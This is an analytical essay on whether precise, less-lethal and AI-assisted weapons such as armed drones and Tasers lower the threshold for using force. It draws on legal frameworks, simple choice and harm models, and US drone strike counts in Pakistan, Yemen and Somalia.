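# Would precise and less-lethal AI targeting lower the threshold for using force?

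## What does it mean to lower the threshold for using force?

The threshold for using force is how serious a situation must be before a state, a military commander or a police officer uses force instead of an alternative such as negotiating, waiting or making an arrest. Many newer weapons are meant to do less harm each time someone uses them. Guided missiles and armed drones strike closer to where their operators aim. Tasers, which send an electric current through the body using wired darts, can stop a person whom an officer might otherwise shoot. AI-enabled targeting is software that finds, ranks, tracks or aims at targets. Some of this software is a decision-support system, which recommends targets or actions to a person who then decides. An autonomous weapon system, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

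The worry about all these weapons is that they make force easier to use, so people will use it where they would once have held back. Defenders answer that some force will be used anyway, and that it is better to use a weapon that spares bystanders or leaves its target alive. The UN General Assembly resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) includes both views in adjoining paragraphs. It lists "lowering the threshold for and escalation of conflicts" among the dangers of autonomous weapons (escalation means that a confrontation grows in intensity or scope after the first use of force). It then recognises that new technologies could help to protect civilians "in certain circumstances".

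An essay on the legal site Just Security takes the defence of precise weapons about as far as it can go, asking whether the law should oblige a commander to choose the more accurate of two available weapons. Nobody has a duty to use weapons at all, the essay notes, so the question arises only "if weapons are to be used". The defence compares weapons after someone has decided to attack, while the worry is that precision makes that decision easier, so both could be right. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, doubts even that precise weapons reduce harm once they are used. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes "widespread and indiscriminate devastation" in the most technologically sophisticated recent conflicts. It is an advocacy paper and gives no figures,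 and a destructive war fought with precise weapons is not in itself evidence that the weapons made the war more likely.

### Who decides

A government decides whether to start or join a conflict, and the General Assembly's resolution refers to the threshold for this decision. A commander decides whether to approve one strike, usually in a conflict already under way. A police officer decides, often in seconds, whether to use force against one person.

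The thresholds can move separately. Owning drones might not make a government more willing to go to war, even if its commanders approve strikes they would have refused when a pilot's life was at stake. Likewise, figures on police Tasers are weak evidence of how cabinets decide on war.

Whether a commander may use force depends on how serious the threat is and how sure the commander must be. Sarah Kreps and Paul Lushenko, writing on the political science site Good Authority in 2021, describe how US presidents have moved between two standards for drone strikes. Barack Obama required "near certainty" that a strike would not injure or kill civilians. Donald Trump appeared to allow "reasonable certainty" where the civilians at risk were adult men, and kept the stricter standard for women and children. A looser standard of certainty allows more strikes even if the threats don't change.

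### Precision and correct identification

Precision is how closely a weapon strikes its aim point. Militaries measure it by circular error probable, the radius of the circle inside which half of the bombs or missiles should land. The Just Security essay gives a figure of at least 305 metres for a fighter-bomber in the autumn of 1944 that released its bomb from medium altitude in a 40-degree dive. For the guided weapons used in the 1991 Gulf War and NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia, the figure was about three metres, which makes the area of the circle roughly ten thousand times smaller. An air force can therefore send fewer aircraft with smaller bombs against the same target, which supports the claim that precise weapons can spare bystanders.

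The measure does not cover who is standing at the aim point. Whether the person or thing aimed at is a lawful target is a separate matter, called correct identification. Suppose police are looking for a violent man in a red jacket, and an officer fires a Taser that works perfectly but hits another man in a red jacket who is walking home from work.

The US military made a mistake of this kind in Kabul on 29 August 2021. The next day a general told reporters that a strike on a vehicle had "successfully hit the target" (Rev, *Pentagon John Kirby & Hank Taylor Press Briefing Transcript August 30*, 2021), which was accurate as a statement about precision. According to a later account by the US Department of Defense, up to six Reaper drones watched a compound that intelligence had linked to the Islamic State's Afghan branch. Observers followed a white car from there for about eight hours. The strike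 team waited until the car stopped, then fired a Hellfire missile set to explode inside it, to spare people nearby.

The missile killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force Inspector General's investigation, summarized in the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021; CIVCAS means civilian casualties), found that the car, its driver and its contents had posed no risk to US forces. It blamed execution errors, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs. According to Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*, the rules for this strike reportedly required only "reasonable certainty".

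Identification can also fail because the facts change after someone records them. An ICRC working paper (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time, then returns to carrying civilians before the attack. On 28 February 2026 a US missile hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children and 14 teachers died. In the CNN report *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore traced the error to old information about a neighbouring naval base.

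凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese report that relays US press accounts of the Pentagon's inquiry, adds that a US analyst had noticed the changes at the site by 2019 but recorded them in a system not linked to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at US Central Command had also expected the Maven Smart System, Palantir's AI-equipped intelligence platform, to flag outdated entries. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it. A more accurate missile would still have hit the wrong target, because the error was in the data.

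This suggests one way that precision could lower the threshold for using force, though it does not show that precision did so in Kabul or Minab. A commander who takes "precise" to mean "only the guilty will die" may approve a strike that the evidence about the target does not support.

### Less-lethal weapons

A less-lethal weapon is meant to stop people without killing them. Examples include batons, pepper spray, tear gas, water cannon and Tasers. Sellers often call such weapons "non-lethal", and so do older official texts. The UN's 1990 principles on police use of firearms, for example, urged states to develop "non-lethal incapacitating weapons". UN Human Rights' *United Nations Human Rights Guidance on Less-Lethal Weapons in Law Enforcement* (2019) avoids the word because any weapon can kill.

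The risk also depends on who is hit, and an officer usually knows very little about that person. The guidance cites a British advisory committee's warning that a Taser may be more likely to affect the heart in people who have heart disease or have taken certain drugs. Deaths are infrequent, but *Incapacitating Weapons*, a guide to police policy from the Stanford Center for Racial Justice, reports that a growing number of Taser uses have ended in death.

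The term "less-lethal" leaves the comparison unstated. A Taser is less dangerous than a pistol but more dangerous than talking, so whether it makes an encounter safer depends on which the officer would have used without it.

### The law on each decision

For the most part, a different body of law governs each of the three decisions. The General Assembly affirmed in its 2025 resolution that all three bodies of law apply to autonomous weapons.

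The UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against each other, except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the authorisation of the UN Security Council. If neither exception applies, a government that uses force acts unlawfully, however accurate its missiles are.

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs how the parties to a conflict fight, no matter who began it. They must distinguish combatants from civilians, take all feasible precautions to limit civilian harm, and not launch attacks they expect to cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage. The ICRC's guide to military AI explains that these rules apply to AI as they do to any other means of warfare. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued that the outdated intelligence behind the Minab strike showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The Inspector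 General, by contrast, found no violation in Kabul, partly because the rules of engagement the strike team followed were understandable given the information it had. A strike that kills only people who posed no threat can therefore still be lawful.

Human rights law governs policing, and it is much stricter about when force may begin. The UN guidance allows officers to use force only when strictly necessary and when no reasonable alternative appears available, and they must use as little as possible. They must try to calm a situation first. They may not use a weapon likely to cause moderate or severe injury just to make someone who is passively resisting obey.

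One weapon can therefore be lawful under one body of law and barred under another. A Hellfire missile is an ordinary weapon against enemy fighters on a battlefield, but it is almost impossible to imagine a lawful arrest that involves one. Other weapons are allowed in policing but barred in war. Police in many countries use expanding bullets, which tend to stay in the body and so are less likely to hit people standing behind the target, but an 1899 declaration bars them in war. Tear gas is a riot control agent, a chemical that irritates the senses and whose effects pass soon after exposure ends. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare but allows it for law enforcement.

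The rules differ because a soldier may generally kill an enemy fighter without first attempting an arrest, while a police officer must justify any use of force. The law of armed conflict therefore concentrates on sparing civilians and preventing needless suffering, and it does not limit the number of strikes. A commander who approves twice as many strikes as before breaks no rule of that law if each strike is lawful. A police officer, however, breaks the rule of necessity each time he or she fires a Taser when talking would have worked.

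The boundary between war and policing is disputed. The UN guidance applies to counterterrorism operations outside the conduct of hostilities, including operations abroad and operations by soldiers. When a government kills a suspect with a drone far from any battlefield, it usually invokes the law of armed conflict, and human rights lawyers often respond that the stricter policing rules applied.

### Substitution, added use and the missing comparison

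Substitution means using a new weapon in place of a more harmful one. Added use means using it where there would otherwise have been less force or none. The Stanford guide quotes police leaders describing both. A former Miami chief, whose department gave officers Tasers as an alternative to guns, recalled 20 months in which they did not fire a bullet. Another leader remembered "a loss of verbal skills by officers" after Tasers arrived, because they "resorted to the use of them frequently" to settle matters faster. Both effects could occur in the same department, with officers firing fewer bullets and also talking less.

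A count of Taser incidents cannot show whether Tasers are replacing more dangerous force or being used where police would otherwise have used none. Imagine that the police in Northtown and in Southtown each record 40 Taser uses in a year. Northtown's officers would otherwise have fired a pistol or swung a baton in every case, while Southtown's would have persuaded the person to cooperate. Tasers have made Northtown safer and Southtown more violent, but the two counts are the same. The UN guidance asks states to consider making police document every use of a less-lethal weapon, which would help investigators judge whether a given use was justified. Those records still would not show what the officer would have done without the weapon.

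Axon, which makes the Taser, says that the weapon has prevented more than 250,000 deaths or serious injuries. That figure can only be an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, and it is only as reliable as its assumptions. The Stanford guide contrasts Miami, where the use of firearms fell sharply after every officer received a Taser, with Chicago, where the police found no decrease in the injuries that officers caused. The two departments measured different outcomes, and shootings can fall while injuries hold steady if officers replace a few shootings with Taser use but add many smaller uses of force.

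Evidence of a lower threshold therefore has to include a comparison with what the same people would have done without the weapon. Nobody can observe that directly, and Kreps and Lushenko conclude that "Proving that drones lower the threshold for conflict is not possible." Strict proof may well be impossible, but researchers can approximate the comparison. They can compare officers on similar shifts, some with Tasers and some without, or give volunteers the same scenario with different weapons to choose from. Comparing one department or country before and after it adopts a weapon is easier but gives weaker evidence, since crime, leaders and wars also change over the same period.

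The signs of a lower threshold depend on who is deciding to use force. A police threshold has probably fallen if officers with Tasers use force in a larger share of comparable encounters, or against people who resist less. A commander's threshold has probably fallen if they order strikes on less important targets, or on weaker evidence. A government's threshold is the hardest to study, because wars are rare and each crisis is different.

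Figures from Kreps and Lushenko can be read in different ways depending on what the US would have done without drones. US officials said during the peak years of the drone programme that they preferred capturing terrorists to killing them. Between 2011 and 2013, however, US forces tried to capture high-profile terrorists only three times and carried out 200 drone strikes, which killed an estimated 1,000 people, 86 of them civilians. If the alternative to most of those strikes was a raid or an arrest, drones replaced a less violent option. If it was bombing by piloted jets, they replaced a deadlier one. If it was doing nothing, those strikes were additional uses of force.

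More frequent use of force also doesn't necessarily mean more total harm. Total harm depends on how often force is used and on the average deaths or injuries per use, so a less harmful weapon can reduce the total even if people use it more often, unless use rises too much. The total also has to include harm that results from not using force. Three days before the Kabul strike, an attack at the city's airport had killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghans, and the people who ordered the strike believed they were preventing another attack.

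## Why might a safer or more precise weapon be used more often?

Using force carries risks for the person who decides to use it. A police officer who fires a pistol may face an inquiry, and a president who sends in troops may have to account for their deaths. A weapon that reduces those risks makes force more attractive compared with talking or waiting, even if the people using it are no more aggressive than before. In *Reply to Wittes and Singh* (Cato Unbound, 2012), the peace scholar David Cortright wrote that drones reduce the costs and risks of armed action and so "lower the inhibitions against using military force". This is plausible, but it is harder to estimate how much more force would be used, and whether the harm it caused would outweigh the harm the weapon prevented.

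### How a new weapon changes the choice

*The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force* (Ba and Grogger, 2018) sketches a model of an officer trying to make an arrest, who can talk, use physical force such as a hold, or fire a gun. The officer weighs the time each option takes, the risk of being injured, the risk of injuring the other person (which the officer may care about only in part) and the risk of discipline, then picks the option with the smallest combined burden. The choice depends on how hard the person resists. Talking works well on someone who barely resists, but becomes slow and dangerous as resistance grows.

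Some invented numbers illustrate the effect of adding a Taser to an officer's options. Suppose a person's resistance runs from 0 to 10, and each option places a burden on the officer, measured in points. The burden of talking is 3 points for each degree of resistance. The burden of a hold is 4 points plus 2 for each degree, and that of shooting is 16 points however hard the person resists. The burden of using a Taser is 1 point for each degree plus a fixed amount, which is 9 points for a cumbersome Taser and 7 for a convenient one.

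| Weapons available | Officer talks | Officer uses a hold | Officer uses a Taser | Officer shoots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Taser | below 4 | 4 to 6 | – | above 6 |
| Cumbersome Taser | below 4 | 4 to 5 | 5 to 7 | above 7 |
| Convenient Taser | below 3.5 | never | 3.5 to 9 | above 9 |

The cumbersome Taser replaces some holds and some shootings, but the officer still talks to everyone below 4, so the threshold for using force has not moved. The convenient Taser replaces many more shootings, because the officer now shoots only above 9. But the officer also fires it at people between 3.5 and 4, whom the officer could once have arrested just by talking. Whatever makes a Taser a better substitute for a gun, such as speed or a lower risk of discipline, tends to make it a better substitute for conversation too. Police researchers call the resulting overuse "lazy cop syndrome".

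The effect on a whole city depends on how many people fall into each band. In one sample of US police forces that Ba and Grogger cite, only about 1 percent of use-of-force incidents involved a firearm. Encounters near the bottom of the scale are far more common, so a small shift there can add many more Taser uses than the number of shootings a large shift at the top prevents.

A police department can try to keep the benefit of Tasers without the overuse by deterring their use only where resistance is low. Chicago's rules allowed officers to use Tasers on people who actively resisted or attacked them, but not on passive resisters. Such a rule changes what officers do only if someone checks that they follow it. From 2009, Chicago's oversight agency, short of resources, investigated only the Taser incidents that involved a death, a serious injury, a minor or a person aged 65 or over. Ba and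 Grogger found no evidence that police shootings fell after the city gave Tasers to patrol officers in 2010.

A commander faces a similar choice between waiting, sending a raiding party and bombing from a jet, and an armed drone adds another option. Obama (2013), in *President Obama Speaks on the U.S. Counterterrorism Strategy*, defended drones only as a substitute for worse options. He argued that conventional aircraft and missiles were less precise, that invasions killed far more civilians, and that doing nothing was "not an option". In the model's terms, this assumes that every strike replaces some other attack, which rules out added use.

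### When more use cancels out less harm

Total harm is the number of uses multiplied by the harm per use. If a new weapon cuts harm per use from h₀ to h₁, total harm falls only if the number of uses grows by less than a factor of h₀/h₁.

In another hypothetical case, an air force carries out 100 strikes a year, and each causes one civilian casualty on average. A new missile cuts that average to 0.4. If the number of strikes stays at 100, casualties fall from 100 to 40. If it doubles to 200, casualties reach 80, still a fifth fewer than before. At 250 strikes, they are back to 100.

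The same calculation can be done using the share of strikes that are additional. Each strike that replaces an old one prevents 0.6 casualties, and each additional strike causes 0.4.

| Added strikes in every 100 with the new missile | Casualties with the old missile | Casualties with the new missile | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 | 60 fewer |
| 25 | 75 | 40 | 35 fewer |
| 50 | 50 | 40 | 10 fewer |
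| 60 | 40 | 40 | none |
| 80 | 20 | 40 | 20 more |

The break-even share of additional uses is 1 − h₁/h₀, where h₀ and h₁ are the harm per use of the old and new weapons. A new weapon that causes a tenth as much harm per use still reduces total harm when almost nine in ten of its uses are additional. One that causes a fifth less harm per use does so only if fewer than one in five of its uses are additional. The concern that total harm will rise is therefore strongest for weapons that are only modestly safer than those they replace.

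These calculations assume that added strikes cause no more casualties than the others, but they may cause more if commanders approve them on weaker evidence. If each added strike causes 0.6 casualties instead of 0.4, the break-even share drops from 60 percent to 50. The calculations also assume that an added strike replaces nothing harmful, and they leave out what the target would have done if left alone. Both simplifications make the new weapon look worse than it is.

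The economist David Friedman applies the same reasoning to war as a whole in *Drones, The Geneva Convention, and Other Ambiguous Goods*. He points out that anything that makes war less destructive reduces the damage in each war but also leads to more war. Which effect is larger depends on what he calls the elasticity of supply of war, meaning how strongly the amount of war responds to how destructive it is. If damage per war falls by 10 percent, total damage also falls unless the amount of war grows by more than about 11 percent. Friedman argues that theory cannot settle which effect is larger, and that the same puzzle applies equally to the Geneva Conventions, which also make war less terrible. Few people would scrap the protection of prisoners on those grounds, so the possibility that a safer weapon will encourage war is not by itself a sufficient reason to reject it.

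People decide how often to use force based on the consequences they face themselves, rather than the total harm to everyone. A new weapon can reduce one far more than the other, a complication that Friedman's version obscures.

### Which costs fall

The clearest case is a weapon that protects only its user. If an air force replaces a crewed jet with a drone that carries the same missile and hits the same targets, the pilot is safer but each strike does the same harm on the ground. The break-even factor is therefore 1, and every additional strike adds to the total harm. Alan Dowd, in the magazine Providence (2016), argues that the risk of losing pilots acts as a last check on presidents. When the Soviet Union shot down Francis Gary Powers's spy plane, Eisenhower faced international humiliation, and the capture of a US helicopter pilot in Mogadishu was a crisis for Clinton. The public hardly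 noticed when drones were lost under Obama. The comparison is a little unfair, since a spy flight over the Soviet Union would have been a scandal even without a captured pilot. Still, losing a drone very likely troubles a president less than losing a crew.

The prospect of civilian harm can also hold a commander back. Walzer (2016), in *Just & Unjust Targeted Killing & Drone Warfare*, recalls that the CIA once located Osama bin Laden's camp in Afghanistan, but surveillance photographs showed children's swings outside some of the huts. The Clinton administration did not attack. A weapon that could kill one man and spare the children would have removed that reason for restraint, and many people would count the resulting strike as a gain. Anderson (2011), in *A Tension Between Efficiencies of Jus in Bello and Jus Ad Bellum*, adds that long-range aircraft used to need large amounts of explosive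 because crews could not aim well from a distance. Drones can carry out small attacks very far away.

Precision can also reduce the civilian harm officials perceive by more than it reduces the actual harm. Foreign Policy In Focus' *As Drones Grown More Precise Their Targets Become Increasingly Vague* quotes Kreps and the philosopher John Kaag, who warned that accuracy may make officials lax about "who exactly should be targeted". They contrasted exact aiming with vague words such as "terrorist" and "enemy combatant". Walzer gives the example of the Obama administration, which, according to a 2012 *New York Times* report, counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants. This made it easier to call a strike proportionate. The administration may later have dropped the rule, but while it lasted it reduced the recorded number of civilian deaths without reducing the actual number.

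Money matters less than the price gap between drones and crewed fighters suggests. Zegart (2014), in *Deterrence in the Drone Age*, puts a Reaper drone at about $12 million and an F-35 fighter at $148 million or more, but a Reaper cannot do most of what an F-35 does. Dowd reports 16.4 accidents per 100,000 flight hours for Reapers against 4.1 for the crewed F-16, and Walzer notes that it takes some 170 people to maintain drones and get them into the air. The price of one strike is probably a minor consideration for the United States, but a poorer state may be able to strike at a distance only if it can buy cheap drones.

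Precise weapons may also be used more often because they attract less public attention. In his 2013 speech, Obama conceded that precision and secrecy together can shield a government from the scrutiny that sending troops would invite. He said they can also tempt a president to see drone strikes as "a cure-all for terrorism". His response was to brief committees of Congress on every strike outside Iraq and Afghanistan. The briefings restore some scrutiny, but only from legislators who mostly cannot discuss what they hear.

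### Moral hazard

The term moral hazard comes from insurance. Someone fully insured against theft may stop locking the door, because the insurer will pay. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2018) explains how Kreps and Kaag applied the idea to drones. They argue that a state that risks no soldiers keeps the benefits of a strike while people living under the drones bear most of the danger, so the state will take on riskier and less necessary operations.

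A commander may strike more often because each strike kills fewer bystanders, which is a response to a real fall in harm. The increase is moral hazard when it happens because the remaining harm falls on someone else.

In *Democratic Militarism*, the political scientist Jonathan Caverley argues that the average voter in a democracy will back an aggressive foreign policy "as long as she can get someone else to pick up the tab". Expensive equipment replaces soldiers, so fewer of them die, and richer taxpayers cover most of the bill. Caverley expects such a country to fight for smaller stakes or with worse odds. The mechanism predates drones. Between 1955 and 1957, France raised its troop numbers in Algeria two and a half times and its spending on the war nearly eightfold, while exemptions kept most of the middle class out of the army. In September 1957, 51 percent of French respondents called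 the war the country's most important problem, but only 9 percent called it the most important for their own family.

Caverley assumes that voters discount harm to foreigners and care little whether force is necessary. Walsh and Schulzke tested the second assumption by asking Americans about a planned attack. People who read that other options were likely to work supported the attack less, and this was as true of drone strikes as of ground assaults. That counts against the idea that drones make the public indifferent to alternatives. But officials order strikes, often in secret, and the public cannot object to strikes it never hears about.

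Walzer worries that drones may lead those officials to lengthen their list of enemies "simply because we can get at them". US officials once tried to add drug dealers to the target list in Afghanistan, arguing that the Taliban profited from the trade. NATO allies apparently blocked the attempt, so partners can replace a check that drones have removed.

### Why cheap force could mean fewer strikes

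A government that can strike with few casualties could also threaten to strike and get what it wants without firing. The argument so far has left out this possibility.

Political scientists call the settlements that both sides would prefer to war the bargaining range. In an invented example, two states dispute something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and the war would cost each side 10. Each can expect 40 from fighting, so both prefer any settlement that gives each of them between 40 and 60. If drones cut one state's cost to 2, it will refuse anything below 48, and the range shrinks from 20 points to 12. Walsh and Schulzke see this as an incentive for more conflict. But they also observe that precise weapons do more damage to the opponent. If the other state's cost rises from 10 to 18, it will settle for as little as 32. The range is then 20 points wide again,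 and the state with drones gets a better deal.

That deal depends on the opponent believing the threat. Costly threats are traditionally seen as the most believable. The United States kept troops in Germany during the Cold War partly because a Soviet invasion would have killed them, which made it believable that Washington would fight. Zegart, who counts lives, money and political will as costs, thinks drones may reverse this. She argues that a costly threat shows only that a government is willing to start fighting. A government can keep drones flying for years, so an opponent cannot count on the public tiring of casualties. If the opponent believes that and gives way, the government does not need to strike.

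Zegart limits the claim in later work. According to Stanford's summary, it applies to the next generation of drones, which could survive in defended airspace, and to cases where a state with armed drones faces one without them. She also expects opponents to develop countermeasures. *Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats*, an article on the website of the research organisation GovAI, similarly argues that autonomous weapons let a strong state threaten a weak one credibly and cheaply, but make little difference between equals.

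Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain's book *Cheap Threats* draws the opposite conclusion from the same fall in the burden of using force. If a government loses nothing by making a threat, it will threaten as readily when bluffing as when serious, so the target learns nothing from the threat. The threat fails, and the government has to use force. Chamberlain reports that US threats succeeded 55 percent of the time during the Cold War and 25 percent afterwards, when war had become less of a burden for the United States. Sechser, in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, finds this evidence thin. The figures rest on 19 cases, and when Sechser reclassifies three doubtful Cold War successes, the Cold War rate falls to 27 percent.

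He also doubts the logic, since nobody should question a country's willingness to do something cheap. He thinks instead that force is not cheap enough. Bombing costs the United States little, but occupying a country costs a great deal, and in 2011 Muammar Gaddafi knew that Obama had ruled out ground troops in Libya. This seems to me the best way to reconcile Chamberlain's cases with Zegart's theory. Cheap drones make a threat of drone strikes believable, but the threat is useless against an opponent who can endure the strikes.

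Threats must also come with a promise that the strikes will stop if the target complies. In an article summarized in the Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021), Kelly Grieco and J. Wesley Hutto argue that drones make this promise hard to believe, because a militant who lays down his weapons is still under constant surveillance by someone who can kill him at little risk. They conclude that armed drones are poor tools of coercion in counterterrorism, where governments have used them most.

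### Higher expectations

Precise weapons may also restrain their owners by leaving them with fewer excuses for killing civilians. Walsh and Schulzke argue that when people know a weapon can spare civilians, they expect it to do so and take each civilian death more seriously. Bomber crews in 1944 could not have met Obama's near-certainty standard for avoiding civilian casualties because their bombing was too inaccurate.

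In the choice model, higher expectations raise the blame for each casualty while the number of casualties per strike falls. If a new missile causes 0.4 casualties per strike instead of 1.0, and each casualty brings two and a half times as much blame, the total blame per strike stays the same and the commander has no more reason to strike than before. But expectations can also fall, as they did when Donald Trump loosened Barack Obama's standard.

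### What to look for

If a new weapon mostly replaces deadlier ones, shootings, raids or bombing should fall by about as much as use of the new weapon rises. If most uses of the new weapon are additional, total use of force should rise.

Moral hazard more narrowly predicts that use should rise when the user's own risk falls, even where people on the ground are no safer. Use should fall again when the user faces serious consequences again, for instance because the other side learns to retaliate or a parliament starts demanding answers. If use instead rose only after a real drop in civilian deaths, that would suggest that commanders do take civilian lives into account.

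Zegart's account would gain support if opponents without drones gave in to threats after few or no strikes, while Chamberlain's would gain support if opponents ignored threats and governments then carried them out. Successful threats are hard to count because they are often private and the side that yields rarely admits why. Long campaigns are easier to see, and hundreds of strikes against the same group are poor evidence that threats against it worked.

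If precision raises expectations, then as weapons improve we should see commanders call off strikes they would once have approved, governments investigate incidents with smaller death tolls, and rules about whom to strike tighten. Walzer fears that the rules will loosen instead.

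## Did armed drones lead governments to strike more often?

The United States has attacked suspected militants in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia since the early 2000s, mostly with drones and often in secret. Several groups count the strikes from press reports, local sources and official statements. The table gives yearly counts by New America, a Washington think tank, as of 9 June 2016, reproduced in Just Security's *New American Foundation (NAF) Data* (2016). Drones carried out about 95 percent of these strikes.

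| Year | Pakistan | Yemen | Somalia | Total | Civilians killed (low to high estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 54 | 2 | 1 | 57 | 98–108 |
| 2010 | 100 | 1 | 0 | 101 | 18–25 |
| 2011 | 72 | 12 | 4 | 88 | 53–67 |
| 2012 | 48 | 56 | 2 | 106 | 20–21 |
| 2013 | 26 | 25 | 2 | 53 | 20–26 |
| 2014 | 22 | 17 | 3 | 42 | 5 |
| 2015 | 10 | 24 | 5 | 39 | 2 |
| 2016 (to 9 June) | 3 | 16 | 9 | 28 | 0–3 |

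The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British newsroom, counted 57 strikes in Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen during George W. Bush's presidency and 563 during Barack Obama's (Purkiss and Serle 2017, *Obama's Covert Drone War in Numbers*). This tenfold rise is often cited as evidence that drones made killing too easy. Having drones made a long campaign possible, but it did not determine how many strikes there would be. The CIA had been striking Pakistan with drones since 2004, yet it did so only five times in 2007. After 2012 the total fell by half in a single year, although the US still had the drones.

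More strikes do not necessarily mean a lower threshold. Because drones can watch an area all day, they can find more targets that meet the old standard. Strikes can then increase even if no official accepts a weaker reason for killing.

Trackers roughly agree on the number of strikes but disagree widely on who died. Long War Journal's *US government releases data on 'counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities'* (2016) counted 471 strikes in Pakistan and Yemen from 2009 to 2015. The US government counted 473, including strikes in other countries. Long War Journal estimated that these strikes killed 207 civilians, while the government admitted to between 64 and 116.

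With that caution, the figures for 2009 and 2010 illustrate how total harm can fall while force becomes more frequent. Strikes rose from 57 to 101, while the low estimate of civilian deaths fell from 98 to 18. Two strikes in Yemen, apparently not carried out by drones, caused 41 of the 98 deaths in 2009. This fits Obama's argument that other weapons were worse, although the evidence comes largely from one disastrous missile attack.

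### Why the strikes rose and fell

Pakistan accounts for most of the fall in strikes, and its government's actions contributed substantially. The notes to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's public dataset *US drone strikes in Pakistan* record that the CIA first flew its drones from bases inside Pakistan. Relations worsened in 2011, and Pakistan expelled the drones, which then had to fly from Afghanistan. Strikes fell from 100 in 2010 to 72 in 2011 and 48 in 2012.

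The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *CIA drone strikes in Pakistan fall to lowest level in 8 years* (2016) gives other explanations for the later decline. The CIA paused its strikes for nearly six months from December 2013 while Pakistan's government tried to make peace with the Taliban, and resumed them when the talks collapsed. A Pakistani ground offensive then drove many militants into Afghanistan, so the CIA may have run out of targets in Pakistan. The US also needed its drones over Iraq and Syria.

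Public anger may have mattered too. In January 2015 a CIA drone killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto, whom al-Qaeda was holding in a basement. The drone's infrared camera could not detect body heat underground. The CIA carried out seven strikes that year before Obama disclosed the deaths in April, and six in the eight months afterwards. That would fit the idea that strikes fall when the people who order them face consequences, but thirteen strikes are too few to establish it. The Bureau thinks there is rarely a single clear cause.

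In Yemen, the enemy's behaviour explains much of the pattern. Al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch seized the port of Mukalla in April 2015, and its leaders gathered there in the open. Twelve of the 21 strikes the Bureau recorded in Yemen that year hit in and around the city. The year's total for Yemen was slightly higher than in 2014, under the same president and rules.

### What the approval rules did

Obama tightened those rules in May 2013 for strikes outside active war zones. Besides meeting the near-certainty standard for civilian harm, officials had to be nearly certain that the intended target was present. The target had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans, and capture had to be infeasible. New America counted half as many strikes in 2013 as in 2012. That comparison overstates the rules' effect, however, because strikes in Pakistan had already fallen by half between 2010 and 2012.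 The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that Obama had secretly exempted Pakistan from the imminent-threat requirement. The rules may have done more to protect civilians than to reduce strikes. The low estimate of civilian deaths fell from 20 in 2013 to five in 2014 and two in 2015, much more steeply than the number of strikes.

Donald Trump's first term is a better test, because the drones and the enemy stayed the same while the rules changed. In March 2017 his administration was reported to have designated parts of Yemen "areas of active hostilities". Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* says this bypassed the elaborate White House approval process that Obama had required. Thirty strikes hit Yemen within about a month, compared with 38 in the whole of 2016. By the end of 2017, according to Airwars' *Eroding Transparency* (2020), the US had declared 133 air strikes and ground actions there.

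Looser rules permitted the surge in strikes under Trump, but they do not fully explain it. A president who wants more strikes will also loosen the rules, so the two tend to occur together. The Sana'a Center, a Yemeni research institute, found that strikes returned to the norms of the Obama years from mid-2018, although Trump never restored Obama's rules.

Strike counts varied most in Somalia. Many of the strikes there involved crewed aircraft, and the figures in the next table come from different trackers. The 2016 count is the Bureau's, published in The New Arab's *Obama's drone war*. The 2017 to 2019 counts come from Forever Wars' *The Largest and Bloodiest U.S. Battlefield in 2025?* (2025), and the 2025 count comes from US Africa Command, quoted in Army Times' *US carried out nearly 50 strikes in Somalia so far this year* (2026). The other two counts come from Long War Journal's *US refocuses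 air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026).

| Period | US strikes in Somalia | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 14 | Obama's 2013 rules, with exceptions for self-defence |
| 2017 | 35 | Trump loosens the rules from March |
| 2018 | 47 | Looser rules |
| 2019 | 63 | Looser rules |
| 2021–2024 | 48 in four years | Joe Biden requires White House approval again |
| 2025 | 124 | Commanders approve strikes |
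| 2026 (to mid-July) | at least 74 | Commanders approve strikes |

In 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued a directive that ended the need for White House approval. Africa Command linked the rise in strikes to that change, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Quietly Oversees Record-Breaking 58 Bombing Strikes In Somalia* (2026). That year the US also gave air support to troops from Puntland, a region in northern Somalia, who were trying to drive Islamic State fighters out of a mountain range. Long War Journal reports that this support partly explains the high numbers. But by New America's count, 75 percent of US strikes in Somalia up to 2025 took place under one president. The willingness to use force varied far more than the technology or the threat.

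These records miss many strikes, so an apparent drop in strikes can simply reflect fewer announcements. US Central Command announced at least 120 strikes in Yemen in 2017, but New America's *The Drones in Pakistan Are Silent* notes that its researchers could find specific reports of only 48 operations. Counts based on the press may miss more than half of the strikes when the military does not publicize them. The US has not acknowledged a strike on al-Qaeda in Yemen since 2020, but the Yemen Data Project, which records air attacks there, counted eight US drone strikes in Biden's last year and 16 in the first year of Trump's second term, as Dave DeCamp reported in *Trump Continues Yemen Drone War With Virtually No Media Attention*.

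### Killing where capture was the stated preference

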